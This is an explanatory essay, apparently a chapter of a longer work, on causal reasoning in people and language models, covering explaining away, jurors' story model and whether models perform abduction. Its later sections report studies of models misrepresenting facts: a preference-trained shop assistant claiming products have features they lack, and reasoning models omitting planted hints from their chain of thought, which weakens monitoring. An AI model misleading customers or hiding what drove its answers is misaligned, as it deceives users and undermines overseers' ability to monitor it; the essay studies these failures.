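The probability of Dana's breakfast is 0.66 before anyone asks about Omar. Learning about Omar's coffee lowers it, although his coffee has no influence on her breakfast. This is called *explaining away*. Once one cause accounts for the effect, the effect gives less reason to believe in another.

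Explaining away doesn't make the rival cause unlikely. Once we learn that Omar made coffee, the probability that Dana had cereal falls back almost to 0.5, where it started. It would fall to exactly 0.5 if Omar's coffee always finished the milk. Someone who concludes that Dana can't have had cereal because Omar made coffee has treated two compatible causes as mutually exclusive. If there is still milk in the fridge, there is nothing to explain away, and the probability that Dana had cereal is 0.17 whether or not Omar made coffee.

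People usually explain away, but less than the noisy-OR rule requires. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that people sometimes assume the causes interact, or see no point in adjusting a belief slightly. The noisy-OR rule also isn't always the right standard. For example, if two kinds of mosquito rarely bite but nearly always bite together, a bite from one is a reason to suspect a bite from the other.

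### Models that keep to the stated rules

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students who had answered the same questions for a study published in 2017. The questions were about short stories on the weather, the economy or society. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The eleven kinds of question included how likely, on a scale from 0 to 100, a highly urbanized society with high mobility is to have low interest in religion.

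The stories don't say how strong or how common the causes are, so no answer is uniquely correct. The researchers therefore compared each reasoner's answers with one another. They measured explaining away as how much less likely a reasoner judged one cause, given the effect, when the other cause was present than when it was absent. In the kitchen example, this is 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35. It was about 0.1 for the students and well above that for most models. In an earlier paper on the same task, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) found some explaining away in 27 of 30 model settings, and in 24 it was stronger than the students'.

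Most models also treated the causes as independent. If nobody has looked in the fridge, learning that Omar had coffee doesn't change how likely it is that Dana had cereal. The students tended to think that one cause made the other more likely. The models' advantage here is fairly recent. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models, and two of them, GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, made this mistake to a greater extent than the students and didn't explain away at all.

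The researchers also fitted the noisy-OR rule to each reasoner's answers and scored each reasoner by subtracting the background rate from the average strength of the two causes. A score of 1 means that the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. The kitchen example scores 0.7. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash came close to 1, which means their answers gave almost no weight to causes that the story didn't mention.

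Replacing the variables with random strings of letters, or adding irrelevant sentences, hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. These changes disrupted smaller and older models more, but writing out a chain of thought often reduced the disruption.

### Room for causes nobody mentioned

Strong explaining away and a low background rate are not two separate findings, because the second helps to produce the first. Here is the kitchen again with different background rates and everything else unchanged:

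| Background rate | Belief in Dana's cereal, no coffee | Belief in Dana's cereal, coffee | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

A consistent reasoner who thought other people finished the milk half the time would explain away about as weakly as the students did. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be reasonable doubt that the story lists every cause.

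The students also answered on a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle. If this effect halved each answer's distance from 50, a student who believed 89 and 54 would report about 70 and 52, and the measured gap would shrink from 35 points to about 18.

Neither point explains the students' other mistake, because the background rate does not affect whether two causes occur together, and a slider that pulls two equal beliefs towards 50 leaves them equal. The students seem to have assumed that the causes tend to occur together, which would also weaken explaining away. If Dana had cereal on 60 per cent of Omar's coffee days and 40 per cent of other days, the gap of 0.35 would fall to 0.21.

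Whether the models' stricter habit is a virtue depends on whether the list of causes is complete. In a puzzle where only Dana and Omar use the milk, the background rate is zero, so ruling out Omar proves that it was Dana. If forty people use the kitchen, ruling out Omar doesn't prove that. Similarly, when a doctor mentions two possible causes of a fever and excludes one, the other doesn't have to be the cause, because there may be causes the doctor didn't mention. The top row of the table assumes a complete list of causes, which is the hardest premise in Bird's argument by elimination.

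Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes, so neither the models nor the students can be marked wrong. An easy test would be to add a sentence to the prompts saying that the effect often has other causes. A model that still kept its background rate near zero would clearly have failed.

Following a stated rule is also easier than working out from data whether one exists. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes 1,000 medical scenarios whose data gave no support for a causal link, as when patients recover equally often with and without a treatment. Every model tested still judged some of the supposed causes effective, a mistake people are also prone to make.

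### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested people and models on 433 short problems that come with no rules and rely on what everyone knows about objects and directions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. In other problems, the reader is given the outcome and has to identify the cause.

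The 142 human participants averaged 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90. Many of the other 44 models, mostly small open ones, did poorly on the same kinds of problem as people did. Gemma-4-12B matched people most closely, with results that correlated with theirs at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, although it scored only 0.61 overall.

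People and models both tended to expect a mentioned action to have an effect. People were right 92 per cent of the time when an action changed an object's state and 79 per cent when it didn't. Irrelevant details also mattered. When the item on the table was coffee, 79 per cent of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said so when it was stew.

When people in a second group later retried the questions they had got wrong, they often repeated the same mistake and defended it in writing, so these weren't lapses of attention. But when almost everyone gives the same wrong answer, the answer key may be at fault. Writers seldom mention a stove that plays no part in the story, so a reader may suppose that the stew is about to go on it. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely option. On the stew problem,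 people may have chosen a plausible story over what the text said, or made a sensible guess about what the text left out.

Their explanation is that people match a whole scene to familiar patterns. "Chicago is north of Ali" brings to mind a map, on which Chicago stays north when Ali turns around, while "the painting is north of Ali" brings to mind a room, where people think in terms of left and right. People did slightly better on compass directions with distant places than with nearby objects (0.64 against 0.58), as this explanation predicts. It also predicts that they would do better on left, right, in front and behind with nearby objects, but they did worse (0.67 with nearby objects against 0.75 with distant places). Distant landmarks may be easier to keep track of, which would explain both results.

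### Switching off parts of the model

Nobody can remove a habit of thought from a person to see what changes, but researchers can switch off parts of an open model. Studdiford and Lupyan worked with *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another, which they also loosely call neurons. They sorted the heads by swapping signals between nearly identical problems:

1. Run the model on "The painting is North of Ali" and note how strongly it prefers the right answer.
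2. Run it again, but replace one head's output with what that head produces for "The mountain is North of Ali". The right answer is the same, so a head that changes the model's preference here is sensitive to content.
3. Do the same with "The painting is South of Ali", where the right answer is different. A head that matters here is sensitive to the abstract relation.

When they set the outputs of the most content-sensitive heads to zero, a few at a time, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Removing the heads most sensitive to abstract relations did less damage than removing heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models, and the activity of the content-sensitive heads was also a better predictor of which problems people would find hard.

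Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models answer like people because they match patterns, and that everyday causal reasoning in people probably works much the same way. They think pattern matching draws on everything known about a situation at once, not just on which words go together, and that this suits a world in which the details usually matter. They also found abstract representations in the models, and don't deny that people have them.

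The experiment shows that the models' resemblance to people depends on these heads. It is weaker evidence about how models or people arrive at an answer. Any system that understands the problems has to register whether Ali bumped the lamp or the glass, so removing the parts that register objects should do harm however the system reasons, and removing them also lowered the models' accuracy. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all later layers. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, and heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison. The evidence about people still consists only of their answers.

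### Whether the two studies conflict

Dettki and colleagues stated the causal rules, measured how closely the answers followed them, and found that models mostly lack human biases. Studdiford and Lupyan found that models share human errors, but their study left the rules out, so a reader had to recall from experience that a stove heats only what is on it. The two studies therefore measured different things, and a model could easily be good at applying a rule but poor at recognizing which rule applies to a story.

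The two studies also differ in what counts as answering like people. In the first, the best models' answers correlated with the students' at about 0.85 because both ranked the situations similarly, even though the models' judgments shifted further. A model can therefore resemble people closely on one measure without showing their bias on another.

The choice of models explains more of the contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which barely reacted to meaningless variable names, is far stronger than the small models from which Studdiford and Lupyan removed attention heads. They also tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which were more accurate than people and made less humanlike errors. They couldn't examine the internals of these two models, so their suggestion that such models also rely on pattern matching, only better tuned to the task, is a conjecture.

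Stronger models do not always make less humanlike errors. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared errors on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how to transform a grid of colours, and found that the weaker models' errors were easier to distinguish from people's. To settle the question for causal reasoning, researchers could give the same models the soup problem with and without the rule that only food on the stove gets warmer. If adding the rule eliminated the errors, the models would have lacked the rule rather than the ability to apply it.

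### Jurors and their stories

Jurors have to combine the evidence they are given with their own background knowledge. In their *story model*, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors do this by building a story of what happened, with motives and causes, and then finding the verdict that fits it.

To test it, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial. It had 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, who claimed that the killing was self-defence. All the students heard the same statements, but each side's came either in the order of the events or in the order in which witnesses had given them:

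| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Order of witnesses | 78% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of witnesses | 63% |
| Order of events | Order of events | 59% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of events | 31% |

By Bayes' rule, the order of the same evidence makes no difference to what it supports. But jurors' verdicts shifted when one side's story was easier to put together than the other's. Verdicts were similar whether both sides were equally clear or equally jumbled, which suggests that the shift didn't come simply from a clear order helping jurors see connections that are really there.

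*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), a later essay on the trial in which the American football star was acquitted of two murders in 1995, lists what makes jurors accept a story. The story should cover the evidence, contain no contradictions, match what typically happens, and have all its parts, including a motive. Jurors are also less confident in a story if a second one is just as coherent. Coverage and consistency test whether a hypothesis fits the evidence, and looking for a second story tests whether the evidence forces the first. Typicality and completeness test neither, and in the office case they make the story in which A steals B's card out of spite more acceptable than the bare claim that B took the document.

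In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, the same psychologists report that jurors do make such mistakes. Jurors give too little weight to whether a witness is credible, and they convict less often when a kidnapping lacks typical features such as a child victim and a ransom note. In a set of mock-jury interviews described by the University of Alaska, 45 per cent of the events that jurors relied on had never come up in testimony. That figure shows how much of a verdict can rest on background knowledge, though it isn't enough to show bad reasoning, because jurors have to fill gaps in the evidence.

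The Simpson trial also involved competing causes. Blood on Simpson's socks might have been there because Simpson was the killer, or because a detective planted it, as the defence alleged. For a juror who believed the allegation, the blood would lose most of its value as evidence of guilt. But planting is not in itself evidence of innocence, since police can frame a guilty person, and in the defence's own account the detective was trying to secure what seemed to be the right result. The juror would still have to judge Simpson's guilt on the other evidence.

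### A failing that people share

Defenders of language models often point to people's errors. They argue that people reason and still make the same errors with the stew, so those errors don't show that a model doesn't reason. The same argument can be made from belief bias in syllogisms and from the many readers who fail to solve a five-minute mystery.

The argument shows that a reasoner could make such an error, but the error can still be evidence that a system doesn't reason. Suppose that 30 per cent of systems that reason from the structure of a problem would fail a certain item, and 90 per cent of systems that go by surface patterns would. Someone who started with even odds should then, after one failure, put the chance that the system reasons from structure at one in four. The defence is strongest on items that nearly everyone fails. If people count as reasoners, a model's mistake about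 the stew is almost no evidence against reasoning, while a mistake about the coffee, which four in five people got right, is stronger evidence.

Studdiford and Lupyan reject the assumption that people were reasoning from structure on these problems. They treat the errors that people and models share as a reason to doubt the usual account of human reasoning. The resemblance between people and models can't show whether both reason from structure or neither does.

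Models and people may also make the same error for different reasons. People struggle with a sentence like "The key the clerk the manager hired lost was found", and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory, because the same people can work it out with time. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this explanation doesn't apply to models, since there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what they do. That may be true of a model that has to answer at once, but it fits poorly with the causal tests, in which a chain of thought often restored the explaining away that irrelevant text had disrupted.

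Philosophers distinguish between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, what shows on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf treat both successes and failures as evidence that further facts can overturn. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that a model may still have an ability it fails to show if something else explains the failure better than a lack of that ability. This is again inference to the best explanation, and the other explanation needs its own support. For example, showing that the format confused a model takes a second test in a different format.

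Comparisons also have to be fair to both sides. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people often get instructions and practice that models don't. In the tests with two causes, the students had studied the rules, passed a test on them and kept a diagram on the screen, while each model got a single prompt. The students still treated independent causes as linked, a mistake most of the models didn't make. Because the students had more help, their mistake is harder to blame on the test conditions than a model's would be.

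## What the errors show about alignment to truth

Some philosophers think language models can't infer causes, however well they score on tests, because of the way they work. If these philosophers are right, even a model's correct explanations are weak evidence of *alignment to truth*, the degree to which a model's assertions depend on what is true or supported rather than on what sounds right.

### The argument from how models work

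Floridi and colleagues argue for this view in four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text.
2. Likely text can be false.
3. A model cannot check its explanations against the world.
4. Its explanations therefore look like abduction, but the model performs none.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of asking a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model may reply that the battery could be weak or the oil too thick, then conclude that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause, even though the user described nothing except the cold. They think the model ends by picking a cause because people usually end such answers that way.

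They say that, in statistical terms, a model draws explanations from its prior and gets no feedback from which to work out a posterior. They also point out that models tend to offer an explanation even when a careful person would ask for more information, and they call this "over-abduction".

Floridi and colleagues answer five objections. One is that the comparison with abduction is too generous, because models infer nothing or often write nonsense. They reply that they are only describing what the output of capable models resembles. Another objection is that the argument will not apply to newer kinds of model. They reply that reasoning models still complete text, some of it out of sight, and that adding an "abduction engine" would confirm that current models lack one.

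The remaining two objections are harder to answer. The first is that models beat people on some reasoning tests. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to practice on similar problems, as with a student who has learned a template. The second is that models answer many causal questions correctly. Floridi and colleagues accept this, but hold that a model has learned only which words go together, so that when it reads "smoke" it predicts the word "fire" rather than inferring, as a person who sees smoke does, that there is a fire.

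As it stands, the reply about templates can't be tested, because any success can be counted as a learned template. To be testable, it must predict that models will fail on problems unlike those in their training text, and the evidence for that prediction is mixed. Most models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in familiar arithmetic problems, but Claude Fable 5 solved a third of the honkaku cases, none of which had appeared online.

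### What training rewards

The first premise is true of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages reward other things. Reasoning models, for example, get rewards for correct final answers, which favour any reasoning that leads to those answers, however unusual its wording. Such rewards work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

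Developers also use *preference training*. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. This could favour typical explanations if raters prefer them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 6,874 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, and people had rated them equally correct. The study measured how typical an answer was by the probability a pretrained model gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

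Zhang and colleagues describe the reward for an answer *y* as its real merit plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here π_ref(y) is the pretrained model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the bias, which they estimated at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. If training then works perfectly, the model's new probabilities are

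$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old probabilities. Any bias towards the typical makes γ greater than 1, which raises high probabilities and lowers low ones.

Suppose γ is 2 in the office case, and the raters don't check the door log, so they see no difference in merit between answers that name A, B or C. The result depends on what the pretrained model relied on:

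| Pretrained model relies on | A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| What is typical | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 |
| The door log | 0.07, 0.92, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |

So the bias raises the probability of whichever answer the pretrained model already favoured, rather than replacing a supported answer with a typical one. In the second row, that answer names the right suspect, but a probability of 0.99 is too high if people can lend their cards. Raters who did check the log would see a real difference in merit, and the second factor in the formula would raise the probability of the answer that names B. The estimates of α don't show how large γ is in practice, partly because Zhang and colleagues used the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

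Later work supports the prediction that answers become less varied, with exceptions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), when prompts called for every option equally often, models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also vary too much, depending on the model and the data.

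Models can often still produce the other answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses with a probability for each, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Someone investigating a failed pump could ask for five causes in the same way, but would need to treat the probabilities with care. When the researchers asked for the names of American states, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each name appears in a large body of training text. Such probabilities measure how typical an answer is rather than how well the evidence supports it.

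### Why likely text can be false

Nobody disputes the second premise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) strengthens it by proving that a well-fitted pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. The paper's main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If that share is 20 per cent, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

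Other errors occur when a model has the facts it needs but uses them badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The question of whether evidence forces a conclusion is like the one about the letters, because the cards, the log and the lending rule are all in the prompt and the same method works for every office. The second premise therefore explains why a model might invent a dead person's birthday, but it gives no reason to think models must misjudge evidence in the prompt.

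### What a model can check

The third premise is also true of a model that has only text to work with, since it can't look inside the office. But many of the tests described so far don't require any information beyond the text. Whether a syllogism about whales is valid doesn't depend on facts about whales, and a conventional program solved every SILICA question from the prompt alone. A model that gets such a question wrong could have checked its answer against the prompt.

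Where the text isn't enough, other systems can supply checks. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that passes is correct no matter how the model produced it. But the checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises describe the world. For a causal explanation, someone first has to turn the evidence into premises. Fable 5 went wrong at this step in the ball-drawing puzzle. It misread a gesture, and its program then confirmed a system based on that misreading.

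Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, combine a model with a different kind of check. They used Corr2Cause, a benchmark that lists which variables are correlated and asks whether some causal claim is true in every diagram of causes that fits the list. This is a direct test of what evidence forces. Their system works in rounds:

1. The language model proposes several diagrams that might fit.
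2. A separate program picks the yes-or-no question that would best tell them apart, such as whether changing X would change Z.
3. The language model answers the question three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. The program updates the probability of each diagram by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the answer is right nine times in ten, and picks the next question.

When GLM-5.1 answered the benchmark's questions directly, it scored 34.2 out of 100. The same model scored 93.2 within this system, with no further training. Five other models improved by similar amounts, so asking a model for a verdict in a single step seems to make poor use of its abilities.

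The "interventions", however, are only questions to the model. Nobody changes X and watches Z. The diagrams X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z, for example, imply the same correlations, so the evidence leaves open whether changing X would change Z, and a model that answers "yes" must have got its answer from something other than that evidence. Roy and Parbhoo treat such answers as equivalent to experiments if the model is right more than half the time, but one would need to show that it is right that often on questions the evidence leaves open. The model may also repeat a mistake when asked again, and the program would count the repetition as new support.

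Their results on larger diagrams are even weaker evidence. The correct answer there is always "no", so a program that always said "no" would beat every model. They also prove that ordinary training can't teach a model to separate very similar diagrams, but the proof covers only training that leaves the model's internal representations almost unchanged.

The need for such additions does show that a model can't verify claims about the world on its own, and Floridi and colleagues think it proves their point. But Semmelweis couldn't have found out what was killing the patients by thought alone either. Someone can reason well about the evidence they have and still need outside evidence to test a hypothesis.

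### Causal parrots

The last step of the argument is that models only appear to reason about causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) suggests how this could happen. A scientist might learn that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements in many places, while a language model can learn it from an encyclopedia. Measurements alone don't generally determine what causes what, but text often states the causes, so a system that learns only correlations between words can still pick up causal facts.

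Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models get causal questions right only because the fact was in the training text and training rewards repeating it. Proving this would require identifying where the facts in the training text came from, showing that repeating them is the best answer under the training objective, and showing that models do repeat them. They consider the first two steps infeasible in practice and tested only how well models answer.

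Some of the questions used invented words, such as whether quabs cause wahrgs if quabs cause blaongs and blaongs cause wahrgs. GPT-3 got none of the six questions of this kind right, while GPT-4 got all six. Because the words were invented, no encyclopedia would have stated the answers. GPT-4 may have learned the general pattern from other examples, but people also apply general patterns to new terms when they reason from a rule. The test is tiny and the rule easy, so the result shows only that the conjecture is too strong if "the fact was in the training text" is taken literally.

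Reading about causes may also teach a model how to investigate them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate an expert who experimented on five variables and then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples, but it had the strongest influence on E in the test systems. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and did almost as well as possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules or correlations. The researchers also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply such strategies to new cases when its prompt included a few examples and explanations.

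Evidence from inside networks is more tentative. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) trained models on real Othello and chess games and tested them on random sequences of legal moves. The models were more likely to produce a legal next move when the researchers could read a clear causal structure from the attention mechanism. This is a correlation, and it depends on how the researchers interpreted attention.

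Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more general result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A decision-making system's *regret* is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If its regret stays low when people change its environment in a sufficiently wide range of ways, anyone who could observe all its choices could work out an approximate causal model of the environment from them. The system must therefore have learned such a model. The proof covers decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses.

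This doesn't establish that any language model has learned such a causal model, because no one has shown that a language model adapts so widely. But it means that a system that only recites causal facts must fail under some changes, so researchers can look for those failures. They have found many, such as models drifting back to real-world facts in what-if questions, but also a good deal of success on invented problems. Current models seem to do more than recite and to have learned some causal structure in some areas, but not enough to reason reliably about causes.

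Whether this counts as abduction depends partly on the definition. If abduction requires understanding grounded in experience of the world, no test of a model's answers will show it. Someone deciding whether to trust an explanation has the narrower concern of whether different evidence would have changed the answer.

### Four readings of a confident mistake

Suppose a model reads the door log and replies that B certainly took the document, although people can lend their cards. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

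- The model could not work out that the log also fits A or C having borrowed the card.
- It could have worked this out, but did not look for rivals to the first explanation it found.
- It gave B a probability of about 0.92, but its answer did not express the doubt.
- It named a definite culprit because training had rewarded answers that readers accept.

All four readings predict this mistake, so a wrong answer by itself can't separate them. Further tests can, because the readings predict different results:

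| Reading | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Could not infer | The model still says the log rules out A when the prompt describes A borrowing B's card |
| Did not look for rivals | The answer becomes correct once the prompt lists the rivals |
| Doubt not expressed | The model's measured probability is well below 1, and it abstains when the prompt sets a high penalty for errors |
| Produced what readers accept | The answer changes with what the reader wants to hear, while the measured probability stays the same |

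The readings can also be true together. For example, preference training might be why a model leaves uncertainty out of its answer. Each test also changes the task a little, since listing the rival explanations may help a model reason as well as prompt it to compare them.

Earlier results suggest different explanations for the errors. Small models that had to answer SILICA's questions without writing out their reasoning were right about half the time, even when the evidence determined the answer, which suggests that they could not infer it that way. Structuring the hypotheses first helped models solve murder mysteries, as one would expect if they had not been looking for rival hypotheses. Models that abstained more often once the prompt included instructions on when to abstain had probably been leaving doubts out of their answers. None of these experiments measured what readers wanted to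 hear.

### Incentives to guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model might not express doubt. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability *p* therefore scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

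MuSR is one of the nine. In its dance-studio murder, a model would have good grounds for answering that the evidence doesn't rule out Homer, but that answer would score zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target *t*. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

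$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that gives B a probability of 0.92 expects 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20 points for naming B, so it should answer. With a target of 0.95, a mistake costs 19 points and the expected score is −0.60, so it should abstain. The evidence and the model's estimate are the same in both cases. Whether a model says "I don't know" therefore depends on the rules as well as on what it has inferred, and a benchmark that never rewards abstention can't show which models would have recognised their doubts.

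This account conflicts with the idea that language models inherently offer explanations regardless of the evidence. If scoring causes the habit, different rewards should change it. Gu and colleagues trained models to abstain far more often when information was missing, which suggests that rewards can do this. But Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks, and there are other possible causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

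A model can only fail to express uncertainty if it has some. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well *calibrated* on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. When a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations for why models make false statements, cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are correct. Accurate estimates for a fixed list of options may not carry over to open explanations, where a model can also be wrong about what the options are.

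### Indifference to truth

The fourth reading is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit in a 1986 essay, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to contradict it, a bullshitter ignores it and may say something true by accident.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn this into a measurement. They ask a model whether a statement is true as a multiple-choice question, and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief *p*. They then record whether the model claims the statement is true when it talks to a user (*y* = 1) or claims it is false (*y* = 0). The *Bullshit Index* is

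$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims over many statements. Take four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Claims about the four statements | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false (sincere) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true (lying) | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false (eager) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
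| True, false, false, true (unrelated) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The index does not measure accuracy. A model that faithfully reports false beliefs scores close to 0, so its mistakes count as honest. A model that lies also scores close to 0, and only the sign of the correlation distinguishes lying from sincerity.

The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. A customer asks for some feature, and the assistant has been told that the cheapest item has it, that the item lacks it, or nothing about it. Liang and colleagues compared a small Llama model before and after preference training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction:

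| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. This is good evidence for the fourth reading in this setting, because the experiment recorded both what the model rated as probable and what it told the customer.

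"Indifferent" may still be slightly too strong. After training, the model made the false claim less often when it had information that the feature was missing than when it had no information, so the facts still had some influence. The index also can't distinguish indifference from eagerness. The eager model in the example claims that a statement is true whenever it gives the statement a probability above 0.15, so its claims depend entirely on its beliefs, even though the rule is bad.

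The result also shouldn't be extended to every wrong answer on a benchmark. The models were small, and their training rewarded pleasing a customer who could see only the price, which is an unusually strong incentive to make false claims. A syllogism test has no customer to please and usually records only the answer. A correlation between beliefs and claims can't be measured from one answer, so one answer can't show indifference to truth. Showing dishonesty would require evidence that the model's own estimate favored a different answer and, on most definitions, that the model aimed to mislead. Floridi and colleagues hold that models can't lie because they have no beliefs or intentions. Liang and colleagues avoid that dispute by defining belief in terms of measured probabilities.

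The same caution applies to correct answers. A model trained only to produce answers that readers accept will be right whenever the answer they accept is true. It can therefore score high on questions whose correct answers also sound right without being aligned to truth at all.

### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

A model's chain of thought can settle which reading is correct only if it is *faithful*, meaning that the steps the model writes are the ones that led to its answer. If it is, one could look in it for rival explanations and doubts.

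Researchers often test this with hints. In the office case, the prompt might add that the manager suspects A. If the model's answer changes from B to A, the hint caused the change. If the chain of thought then argues from A's record and never mentions the manager, it has left out that cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested reasoning models with planted hints and found that they did not always mention the hints they used.

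*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem in ordinary benchmark questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did this less than ordinary ones, but still did it.

Another method is to interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the steps probably didn't produce it. The paper's review of this and later work suggests that faithfulness varies with both the task and the model, so a good result on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how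 far a reader can use the reasoning to keep watch on the model. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

Unfaithful reasoning isn't proof of dishonesty either. Some students in the 1983 study gave logical-sounding reasons for answers they had probably chosen by belief, and nobody accuses them of lying. Asking a model for reasons can also produce more padding. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason before giving advice, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percentage points, and literally true but misleading statements rose by 11.5. The exact figures are uncertain because a model judge applied these labels, and people who labelled the same kind of material agreed with one another only slightly.

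The contents of a chain of thought are therefore easier to interpret than its omissions. If the model never mentions lending in its reasoning about the missing document, it may have overlooked the possibility or may have used it without writing it down. If the model writes that A could have borrowed the card but still answers "B, certainly", it had the rival explanation and must have gone wrong later, either in judging how much that explanation mattered or in reporting the doubt.
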